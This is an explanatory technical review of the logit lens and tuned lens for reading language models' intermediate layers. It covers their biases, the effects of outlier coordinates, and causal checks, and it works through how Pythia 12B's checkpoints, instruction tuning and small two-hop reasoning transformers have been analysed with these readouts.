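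A few coordinates of the hidden state can also vary far more than the others. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such coordinates, which then dominate the variation in the hidden states. They affect the lens through the final normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation across coordinates. Pythia 12B has 5,120 coordinates. If 5,119 of them have a typical size of 1 and average zero, and the last one equals 1,000, the standard deviation is about 14. Normalisation then shrinks the ordinary coordinates 14-fold. The large coordinate comes out at about 71, so it pushes the prediction strongly towards tokens with large unembedding weights there. If the last layers normally cancel this coordinate, both distortions appear in the middle-layer reading but not in the model's output.

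*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes one kind of extreme value, in which coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These values are nearly the same for every input and are concentrated at one token position, so applying the logit lens at a different position avoids their direct effect on the normalisation.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied coordinates of the last layer that are extreme on most inputs. Pythia 12B has 36 of these. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. When they zeroed all the other coordinates instead, the model predicted just 195 distinct tokens across 50,000 texts, and it predicted "the" more than 15,000 times. The 36 coordinates evidently push predictions towards common words. Most of them are not extreme in earlier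 layers, so a middle-layer reading lacks much of the push present in the final output.

For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together. Even with the two outlier coordinates removed, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased, and the last layer often differed sharply from those just before it. They call this representation drift and take it as a sign that layers encode the same features differently. Covariance alone can't establish that, because it would also change if later layers held different information. Testing whether a fixed change of coordinates corrects the logit lens's readings gives better evidence.

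### How large the bias is

Belrose and colleagues call the lens biased if it systematically gives some tokens more or less probability than the final layer does. To measure this, they average the final layer's probability for each token v over all positions in a large sample of text, which gives p(v). The same average for the lens at layer k gives q_k(v). The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

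D_KL(p ‖ q_k) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q_k(v)]

The divergence is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B. It is an average of the logarithm of a ratio, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. A divergence of 4 bits therefore means that the lens typically underestimates a token's probability by a factor of 16, and 5 bits means a factor of 32. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although the larger model is 75 times the size of the smaller.

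Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of readings across layers can't be a belief updating on evidence, because the readings move in a direction that an observer can predict, and a rational agent's beliefs should not. If the lens always gives a token too low a probability at layer 10, an observer can predict without looking at the prompt that the probability will rise in later layers.

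Low bias alone does not make a lens good. A readout that returned the overall token frequencies at every position would have no bias, but it would carry no information about any particular prompt. A lens with a large bias can still be partly reliable for comparing prompts. If it underrates "Paris" by the same amount everywhere, "Paris" will still score higher on prompts about France than on prompts about Japan.

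### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds two corrections to the logit lens. The first replaces the zero that stood in for the later updates with a learned constant vector b_k:

LogitLens(h_k + b_k)

This can absorb the average contribution of the later layers. It can't undo drift, because it shifts every hidden state by the same amount. The second correction therefore multiplies the hidden state by a learned square matrix A_k, which converts layer k's coordinates into those of the final layer:

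TunedLens_k(h_k) = LogitLens(A_k h_k + b_k) = W_U norm(A_k h_k + b_k)

Suppose a middle layer encodes "Paris" along (1, 0), while the unembedding row for "Paris" points along (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "Paris" a logit of 0. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates fixes this for every prompt. The matrix can also shrink an overly large coordinate before normalisation.

Belrose and colleagues froze the model and chose A_k and b_k to minimise the average of

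D_KL(model's final distribution ‖ TunedLens_k(h_k))

over ordinary text. The training target is the model's own prediction, not the correct next token. Training starts with A_k as the identity matrix, so that the lens initially makes no change of coordinates, and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. A full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Learning a new unembedding for each layer needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

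The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B, and it predicted text better across the models tested. On Pythia, its results also varied less between separately trained models. This suggests that some of the differences the logit lens shows between checkpoints may come from how well each checkpoint suits the lens.

Another experiment ties the improvement to drift. Belrose and colleagues applied the correction learned for one layer of Pythia 12B to the other layers and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Nearby layers suffered little. The penalty was larger where the covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. Corrections learned on layers with the outlier coordinates also transferred worse to layers without them than the other way round. (Corrections learned on a base model carry over to fine-tuned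 versions too, which becomes relevant in "Refitting the readout at each checkpoint".)

### Testing the tuned lens against the model

A learned readout might base its predictions on features that the model ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most, then for the most influential direction orthogonal to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset. Setting it to zero would have been less fair, because a component may always be large and positive, which would make zero an abnormal value.

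They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers. For both the lens and the model, they measured a direction's influence as the KL divergence between the outputs before and after removing it. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

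The match was weaker the other way around. Removing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. The search also started from the lens, so it was not designed to find directions that only the model uses.

The second test, stimulus-response alignment, measures whether the lens and the model also change in the same way. If altering a hidden state raises the probability of "dog" under the lens, it should raise it in the model's output too. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen input. The resulting change in the lens's distribution is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final distribution is the response. They compared the two with a form of cosine similarity on log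 probabilities that gives rare tokens little weight. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher at later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

### What a learned correction can add

Neither test rules out that the tuned lens performs some of the later layers' computation. Suppose a middle layer represents "the subject is France" along one direction and "the question asks for a capital" along another, and no layer has yet combined them. The correction can learn to add 2 to the logits of "Paris" and "euro" for the first direction, and 2 to those of "Paris" and "London" for the second. "Paris" then scores 4 and the others 2, so the lens produces the answer just by adding. Because the model uses both directions in later layers, removing either one would change both the lens's prediction and the model's.

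This makes it hard to interpret cases where the tuned lens shows an answer much earlier than the logit lens does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* with "worst" after "best of times". The logit lens shows the relevant components only at layers 9 to 11. With a tuned lens they are readable from layer 3, and one at layer 5 decodes to "opposite". The paper takes this to mean that the computation was already present at the earlier layers, in rotated coordinates. The word "opposite" is good evidence for that, since it looks like a step towards the answer rather than the answer itself. But a component at layer 3 already promotes "worst", and in that case the tuned lens's correction may have supplied the last step.

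*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-token probabilities the researchers could calculate. Tuned lens readings from the early and middle layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's own output did, so the tuned lens does not simply copy the final output back to earlier layers. Nobody had trained the lens on the true probabilities, so the paper attributes the better predictions to the model. It suggests that later layers pull the output towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

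A tuned lens also tends to predict common words when it has little information, because that keeps its training loss low. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that over 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% at the final layer. They interpret these early predictions as the model's own guesses and report that tests of the lens support this.

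They also checked a different finding with activation patching, which doesn't use the lens. They copied hidden states from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens began to rank the valid options first. This is good evidence that answer options emerge as the lens shows, but it doesn't test the claim about frequent words.

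A learned correction can also make readings worse. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where language models receive image data. The tuned lenses improved on the logit lens in only one of four model pairs, by 1.8 percentage points. In a pair where the logit lens already worked fairly well, the tuned lens reduced the share of interpretable readings by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31.

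### Where the logit lens agrees with other methods

On many models the logit lens is less accurate than the tuned lens but leads to similar conclusions. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, compared how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
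| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both columns rise fastest from layer 7 to layer 9. The logit lens lags the tuned lens by a layer or two for much of the network. For example, it first passes 16% at layer 7, while the tuned lens does so at layer 5. A study of GPT-2 Small could therefore rely on the logit lens for the general shape of the curve, but not for the exact layer at which a prediction appears.

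In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer in its written reasoning. They counted the model as settled once the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They checked the lens against Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another run of the model and uses the text generated there to interpret the state. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer.

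Only the logit lens found an answer in 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer. In nearly all other disagreements, Patchscopes found an answer that the logit lens missed. In these models, a positive logit lens reading was therefore fairly trustworthy, but a negative one was much less so.

Tuned lenses gave the same yes-or-no classification as the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two readouts can differ a lot in probability and still fall on the same side of a threshold, and both use the same unembedding. The result also comes from recent models such as Llama and Qwen, so it doesn't show that the logit lens is reliable on GPT-Neo or BLOOM.

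Li and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states, subtracting the component along the answer token's unembedding direction. This switched answers between correct and incorrect in up to 55% of cases for one 32-billion-parameter model. But they tried several subtraction strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. Strength 1 removes the component, while strength 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. The experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but the effect of such a strong reversal is weak evidence of how much the model normally depends on that direction.

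### What a reading does not establish

A prediction may be present even when the logit lens can't read it. In the clearest case, Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B classification tasks with deliberately wrong examples in the prompt, and used tuned lenses to read its answers at each layer. Accuracy peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. The logit lens works too poorly on this model to reveal the pattern.

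Learned readouts can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states, recovered little about the count from the middle-layer states at the objects' positions, but patching those states changed the models' answers.

The same study found the opposite at the final layer. Probes there could read the count accurately from the objects' positions, but the model wasn't using that information, since patching those states no longer affected the prediction.

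In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Probes could often recover details the question never mentioned, such as the sphere's size and material, from tuned lens readings for the top two answer tokens. This doesn't mean the details affected the answer.

Later layers can also override an answer that was readable earlier. Datta and colleagues argue that this happens when models count letters in words. The models they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. But on words the probes had not been trained on, probes at most layers recovered the correct count from the hidden state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information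 had not reached that position.

They then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly, and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the multi-layer perceptron in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. Attention in the last layer added 9 points, and the last perceptron added another 8. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the last perceptron produced almost all the effect, adding about 7.5 points.

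The gap can widen without the correct answer being suppressed. If the wrong answer goes from 0.01 to 0.5 while the correct one goes from 0.01 to 0.3, the gap grows although both have gained. The patching results are more direct evidence of suppression. Replacing the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) in Qwen's last layer with its output from a prompt the model answered correctly made the answer worse. Together, the probes and the patching are reasonable evidence that late layers work against a count the model has partly computed. A middle-layer prediction can therefore sharpen during training without the model's answer improving.

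### Faults that change during training

All the failures above come from fully trained models. There is good reason to think that the faults change during training, so they could distort the direction of a training curve, whereas a constant effect would distort only its level.

Extreme values develop during training, so *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracked them through more than 150 checkpoints of each of nine Pythia models. These values also depend on the training method. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which training with a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, prevented the usual outliers. Macocco and colleagues found that the last layer's outlier coordinates emerge early in training, after a phase in which the model predicts frequent words by other means.

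In the earlier example with 5,120 coordinates, reducing the large coordinate from 1,000 to 100 lowers the standard deviation from 14 to about 1.7. Suppose the ordinary coordinates favour "Paris" over "London" by the same amount at two checkpoints, and the large coordinate favours neither. If the large coordinate grows from 100 to 1,000 between them, the logit difference falls from 4.1 to 0.5, and the model would seem to have lost the answer at that layer. The reverse change would look like dramatic sharpening, even though the ordinary coordinates favour "Paris" by the same amount as before.

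The output matrix that the lens uses changes most at the start of training. In an untied OLMo 1B model, Lopardo and colleagues found that by step 20,000 the output matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with its starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. Most of this difference arose in the first few thousand steps. In a tied model, changes to the output matrix also change the vectors that enter the first layer. A tied model could start with the fault seen in OPT, where the lens returns the input token, and lose it as the early layers learn to overwrite that token. The probability of "Paris" would then rise because the probability of the input token "is" had fallen, while its lead over "London" stayed the same.

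Average contributions can also move between layers during training. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, the lens at layer 12 gives "Paris" a logit 1 lower than "London", and the later layers raise "Paris" by 2 relative to "London" on every prompt, whatever the country. The final output then favours "Paris" by 1. By a later checkpoint, the layers below 12 add that constant instead. The lens at layer 12 now favours "Paris" by 1, while the final output is unchanged.

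Scoring "Paris" on prompts about other countries would expose this, since the difference would rise there too. Another check is to calculate the average of all updates after layer 12 at each checkpoint and add it to the hidden state before applying the lens. Ignoring normalisation, the corrected reading in this example is 1 at both checkpoints, so the apparent sharpening disappears.

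## Learning order and depth in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues and Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) both studied the public checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Belrose and colleagues found that answers the model settles on early in training also tend to appear in early layers. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, by Wei, Du and colleagues, found that the middle layers resemble the final layer less as pretraining continues. These results seem to disagree, since the first might suggest that training moves predictions into earlier layers and the second that it moves them towards later ones.

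### Prediction depth and iteration learned

Belrose and colleagues used prediction depth to measure how difficult an example is for a model. They reasoned that if an easy question needs less computation than a hard one, its answer should stop changing at an earlier layer. They checked prediction depth against the iteration learned, an established measure of difficulty that comes from training. An earlier study they cite had found that the two measures are correlated in image classifiers.

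Both measures depend on the last change of answer. Here is an invented question with options A to D, for a model with six layers and six checkpoints:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer after this many thousand steps | B | B | C | A | C | C |
| Lens reading at this layer of the final checkpoint | A | C | B | C | C | C |

The iteration learned is 5,000, because the prediction of C at step 3,000 did not last. The prediction depth is 4, because the last change happens at layer 4. Neither measure depends on whether C is correct, so a model that settles permanently on a wrong answer counts as having "learned" it.

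Belrose and colleagues recorded the top answer to every question in a set of multiple-choice tasks at 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of the Pythia 12B model trained on deduplicated text. They used these answers to determine the iteration learned. They then applied a lens to only the final checkpoint and recorded the top answer at every layer to determine the prediction depth.

For each task, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two measures. This correlation compares only the order of the examples. Suppose a model learns four questions after 3,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000 steps, and the questions' prediction depths are 8, 20, 14 and 30. The correlation is 0.8, because only the middle two questions are out of order.

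The table below gives results for the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, and the plain logit lens. The last column shows roughly what random guessing would score.

| Task | Subject | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% | 50% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) | – |
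| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% | 25% |
| SciQ | Science | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% | 50% |
| LogiQA | Logic puzzles | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% | 25% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% | 50% |
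| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% | 33% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% | 50% |

With the tuned lens, the correlation is positive on every task, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. With the logit lens, it ranges from −0.340 to 0.620 and is lower than with the tuned lens on 8 of the 11 tasks.

The choice of lens hardly matters on PiQA, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where the two correlations differ by less than 0.08. The model also beats guessing by the widest margins on these tasks. The five largest differences are on QQP, QNLI, SST-2, LogiQA and RTE. All of these except LogiQA have the same two labels on every question, such as "yes" and "no", so a lens with a constant bias towards one label could distort the order of the examples.

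This could make the correlation negative if the logit lens favours "yes" at every middle layer, whatever the prompt. Questions that the model finally answers "yes" would then seem settled at an early layer, and the "no" questions only near the last layer. If the early checkpoints also answered "no" to almost everything, the "no" questions would have the lowest iteration learned. The correlation would then be negative for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the questions. This is only a guess about QQP, and the lenses differ little on MNLI, which also has fixed labels.

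A default answer could also inflate the tuned lens's correlations. If the early layers and the early checkpoints both lean towards "no", questions whose final answer is "no" settle early on both measures. Calculating the correlation separately for each final answer would remove this effect.

Low accuracy on some tasks also limits what the correlations show about learning. The final model scores below chance on LogiQA, so the answer it is counted as learning is wrong for nearly four in five questions. On QNLI, it scores only 3 percentage points above chance. The correlations on such tasks reflect when answers stop changing, but are little evidence of when the model learns correct ones. PiQA, ARC-Easy and SciQ provide better evidence about learning, and the tuned lens's correlation on these tasks is between 0.53 and 0.66.

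### Why late learning might go with late layers

One explanation is that hard questions take longer to learn and need more layers to answer. Another is that an answer first becomes available near the end of the network and moves to earlier layers as training continues. Answers the model learned early would then have had more time to move.

Both explanations predict the same correlation at the final checkpoint, the only one where Belrose and colleagues used a lens, so the published correlation doesn't show that any middle-layer prediction sharpened during training. Applying a lens at all 143 checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations. If answers move to earlier layers during training, a question's prediction depth should keep falling after the model has learned the answer. If difficulty alone sets the depth, the depth should stay about the same.

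Some of the correlation may come from questions where two options have nearly equal scores. A small change from another thousand training steps or another layer can then reverse their order. If the model answers a question the same way from step 10,000 onwards, except for one reversal at step 140,000, the question's iteration learned is 141,000. Such questions would tend to score high on both measures even if they are not otherwise hard. Comparing only questions with similar final margins would control for this, and the control would matter most on tasks near chance.

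Word frequency is another possible common cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that low-frequency tokens converged at later layers than very common ones in five Pythia models. Tuned lenses gave a gap 0.73 to 1.25 times as large, so the gap was not specific to the logit lens. (Those tuned lenses were trained on random token sequences, so they may fit ordinary text less well than the ones Belrose and colleagues trained.) Language models also learn overall word frequencies before they learn to use context. A rare answer could therefore appear late in training and at a late layer even if the two had no direct connection.

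### Similarity to the final layer during pretraining

Wei and colleagues were studying early exit, which saves computation by stopping at a middle layer when its prediction is good enough. They needed to know how closely each layer matches the last one, so they calculated a cosine similarity:

S_k = (h_k · h_L) / (‖h_k‖ ‖h_L‖)

Here h_k is the hidden state at layer k and h_L is the one at the final layer. They also used two other versions. One applies the same formula to the two layers' logits, with the middle layer's logits computed with the model's own output head. The other measures the overlap between the ten most likely tokens at each layer. Their main experiments used 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

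Earlier in Pythia 12B's training, similarity rises roughly linearly with depth. By step 143,000, it stays low and flat across the middle layers, then rises towards the end. Wei and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, with the middle layers having taken on more complex processing and the last layers now making the decisive changes to the prediction.

Neither the caption nor the discussion of the Pythia plot specifies which similarity it shows or which prompts were used. The formula uses hidden states by default, but Wei and colleagues based their overall early-exit score mainly on logit similarity, so the plot could show either. The difference could be important. In Qwen2-7B, logit similarity stayed low or negative through most layers while the overlap in likely tokens rose. In GPT-OSS-20B, logit similarity was high and stable throughout while the overlap fluctuated.

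If the plot shows hidden states, a few extreme coordinates in Pythia 12B could produce the plateau. Suppose 5,119 of the 5,120 coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the remaining one is 1,000 at a middle layer but 0 at the final layer. Even if the other 5,119 are identical at both layers, the cosine similarity between the layers is 0.07. If the large coordinate is 1,000 at both layers, the similarity is about 0.99 even when the rest are unrelated. Extreme coordinates grow during training, so the plateau might appear because they grew in the middle layers and the last layers removed them.

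When the formula is applied to logits, adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the predictions. Suppose three tokens have logits (2, 1, 0) at a middle layer and (0, 1, 2) at the final layer. The rankings are opposite and the cosine similarity is 0.2. Adding 10 to every logit raises the similarity to 0.99. Subtracting the mean logit first gives −1 in both cases, which describes the disagreement much better, but the formula doesn't do this. A change during training that shifts all the logits by the same amount could therefore change the curve without altering any prediction.

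A high similarity early in training also needn't mean that the middle layers have a good prediction. Imagine a network in which every layer adds a random update of the same length, and the starting vector is small enough to ignore. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so after k of L layers

S_k ≈ k / (√k √L) = √(k/L)

Halfway through the network, the similarity is already 0.71, even though the network computes nothing useful. The middle state resembles the final state because it contains half of the final sum.

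The similarity between the middle state and the final state can fall just because the later layers start to contribute more. If the state at layer 18 is (1, 0) and the later layers add (0, 3), the final state is (1, 3) and the cosine similarity is 0.32, even though the final state still contains all of the layer 18 state.

### Whether the results conflict

Both results can be true because Belrose and colleagues ranked examples against each other at one checkpoint, while Wei and colleagues compared curves from several checkpoints. Suppose further training makes every answer in the earlier example settle five layers later. The prediction depths change from 8, 20, 14 and 30 to 13, 25, 19 and 35, but their correlation with the iteration learned is still 0.8.

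A particular prediction can also sharpen while the average similarity falls. These invented logits, with the mean already subtracted, show a prompt about the capital of France:

| | "Paris" | "London" | "the" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, middle layer | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Early checkpoint, final layer | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Later checkpoint, middle layer | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Later checkpoint, final layer | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

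At the middle layer, "Paris" goes from last place to first. The cosine similarity between the two layers falls from 0.90 to 0.32 because their predictions for the other tokens now differ. In a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token usually has far less influence on the cosine.

Wei and colleagues found that hidden-state similarity varied little between inputs in almost all the models they tested. It is therefore a stable description of a model, but a poor way to identify which prompts the model answers early. Prediction depth is useful for that because it varies between prompts.

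They also tested whether similarity predicts usable answers. On a set of mathematics problems, they made Qwen3-8B stop at the first layer whose similarity to the final layer passed a threshold. This saves no computation, because calculating the similarity requires running the whole model. With a low threshold on logit similarity, the model skipped many layers but lost a lot of accuracy, so moderately similar logits were evidently not enough to preserve its answers.

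*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) gives cosine similarity a larger role. It measures the similarity between layers for each example and uses it to justify applying the last layer's classifier directly to earlier layers. This makes sense when similarity is very high, because two hidden states that point in exactly the same direction become identical after normalisation (apart from the effect of its tiny constant) and so give the same prediction. But at a similarity of 0.3, the two predictions could be related in almost any way, and the disputed part of the Pythia curve is the low part.

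*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that a hidden state can change greatly with little effect on the output. The researchers studied seven models, including three from the Pythia suite, at eight checkpoints each. They broke hidden states into components, kept some of them, and ran the rest of the network on the result. When they chose components to preserve the model's output, they kept only 6.6% of the total, counting partly kept components as fractions, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

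The rebuilt states had a squared error of 0.96 times the variance of the original states, barely better than using a single average state for all of them. When Bernas and colleagues chose components to reproduce the states themselves, they had to keep 73%, and the error was still 0.22. These are medians over models, layers and checkpoints, so they may not hold for the middle of Pythia 12B. Still, they make low similarity weak evidence that a layer has lost the information needed for the model's prediction.

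### The effect of instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with an instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. In the tuned version, the logits came to match those of the final layer at a later layer than in the base version. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains the final output directly. Comparing two finished models can't show when during tuning the change happened.

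In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) tested the effect more thoroughly on six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3 4B and OLMo 2 7B. Zhou measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the same model's final prediction. Unlike the cosine of raw logits, this measure doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount.

A model with a more confident final output could seem to settle later just because that output is more extreme. Zhou therefore matched token positions on the confidence and entropy of the final prediction, and on the margin between its top two tokens. The tuned models' late layers were still further from their final predictions, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. Their top token also changed more often in the remaining layers, a check that doesn't use the final distribution for comparison.

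The chat template, the extra text that marks who is speaking, accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the two kinds of model. Zhou fed the same continuations to both, and the gap was 1.181 nats when the tuned models received their template and 0.549 nats when they did not.

To find out which layers cause the delay, Zhou swapped multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) between the paired models while keeping the text fixed. Putting a tuned model's late MLPs into its base model increased the divergence in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats, and the reverse swap reduced it by 0.51. Swaps in early or middle layers had smaller effects, and random changes of matched size to the late layers had almost none. Zhou then repeated the late swaps while varying the width and position of the group of layers. The reverse swap still had a clear effect, but putting the tuned MLPs into the base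 model increased the divergence by only 0.07 nats, which Zhou could not distinguish from zero. Late MLPs seem to matter most, but the results don't isolate a particular group of layers.

A model can appear to settle later because of how settling is defined. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares base and tuned models partly by the layer where the divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. If the divergences over four layers are 10, 6, 4 and 1, that is layer 3. If training lowers only the first value, to 7, the threshold drops from 5 to 3.5 and the settling layer becomes layer 4, even though the first layer is now closer to the final output.

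### Layers that are harder to read but do more

A middle layer can become less readable through the logit lens because it has started to compute information that later layers use. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, layer 12 mostly raises the logits of common words, but by a later checkpoint it instead encodes that the subject is France and that the answer should be a capital. Neither fact is a prediction of the next token, so the unembedding may turn both into small, scattered changes in the logits. The lens reading becomes vaguer and less similar to the final layer's, while the later layers combine the two facts to produce "Paris".

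Activation patching at each checkpoint could test this. The test would copy layer 12's state from a prompt about Japan into the prompt about France and measure how strongly this pushes the answer towards "Tokyo". If the effect grew over training, layer 12 would be supplying more of what the answer depends on, even if its lens reading was poor. Wei and colleagues' comparison of Pythia checkpoints includes no such intervention, so their account of specialisation remains a plausible interpretation of the curve.

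Models that gain layers during training provide more direct evidence. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2025) compares two methods of growing a model, MIDAS and LIDAS, against ordinary training at a fixed depth. Both methods start with four layers and repeatedly insert four more in the middle, copied from existing layers. MIDAS copies a whole block of four, while LIDAS copies the layers around the exact midpoint. The copies start out identical to the originals and diverge from them as training continues. The largest models have 1.7 billion parameters and finish with 24 layers.

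Kapl and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer and compared its top five tokens with those of the final output. In the later layers, the overlap was lower in the grown models than in the ordinary one. On a task that requires looking up a variable's value, readings from the ordinary model were nearly as accurate as its final output by layer 18, while readings from the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers also damaged the grown models more, so those layers were contributing to the answers and were not just harder for the lens to read.

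The grown models did better on reasoning tests, with almost the same loss on ordinary text:

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Loss on held-out text | Arithmetic word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.38% |

LN-Scaling instead keeps the depth fixed and scales down the normalised values in deeper layers to make those layers more useful. By the tuned lens measures it had the opposite effect, because its predictions matched the final output at an earlier layer than the ordinary model's did. It still beat both the ordinary model and MIDAS on the simple reasoning tasks, though it did worst on the word problems. Evidently, a model can improve at some kinds of reasoning even when its predictions settle in earlier layers.

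## Two-step questions in small transformers

Pythia 12B's middle layers are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows which tokens they should favour. Two-hop questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Picasso was born?", avoid this problem. The answer, Madrid, follows from the facts that Picasso was born in Spain and that Madrid is Spain's capital. Spain is the bridge entity, the unstated answer to the first step and the starting point of the second. If a model works through both steps, "Spain" should be present somewhere in its middle layers, and the logit lens may detect it.

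A model could also give the right answer without using Spain, because Picasso's *Guernica* hangs in Madrid and the two names often appear together in ordinary text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about meaningless tokens. The researchers know the correct bridge entity for every question, choose which combinations of facts the model sees, and can save as many checkpoints as they like. However, the data looks little like ordinary text, and the networks have only a few layers.

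### Memorising first, generalising later

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset that much of the later work uses. It contains 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to another random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question consists of three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. In this format, the example would be "Picasso, birth country, capital", and the model has to predict "Madrid". The model is an eight-layer transformer like GPT-2.

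The training data includes all 40,000 single facts. It also includes some of the two-hop questions that combine 38,000 of these facts (the paired facts). The other 2,000 (the isolated facts) never appear in a two-hop training question. The main experiment used 7.2 two-hop training questions per paired fact, or 273,600 in total.

The model fitted over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of paired facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new combinations approached 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

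Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much each solution has to store. With nine two-hop questions per paired fact, a model that memorises everything stores about 382,000 items. A model that works through both steps stores at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay gradually favours the more compact solution. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made generalisation faster. The delay also depends on the data. With 18 two-hop questions per paired fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set.

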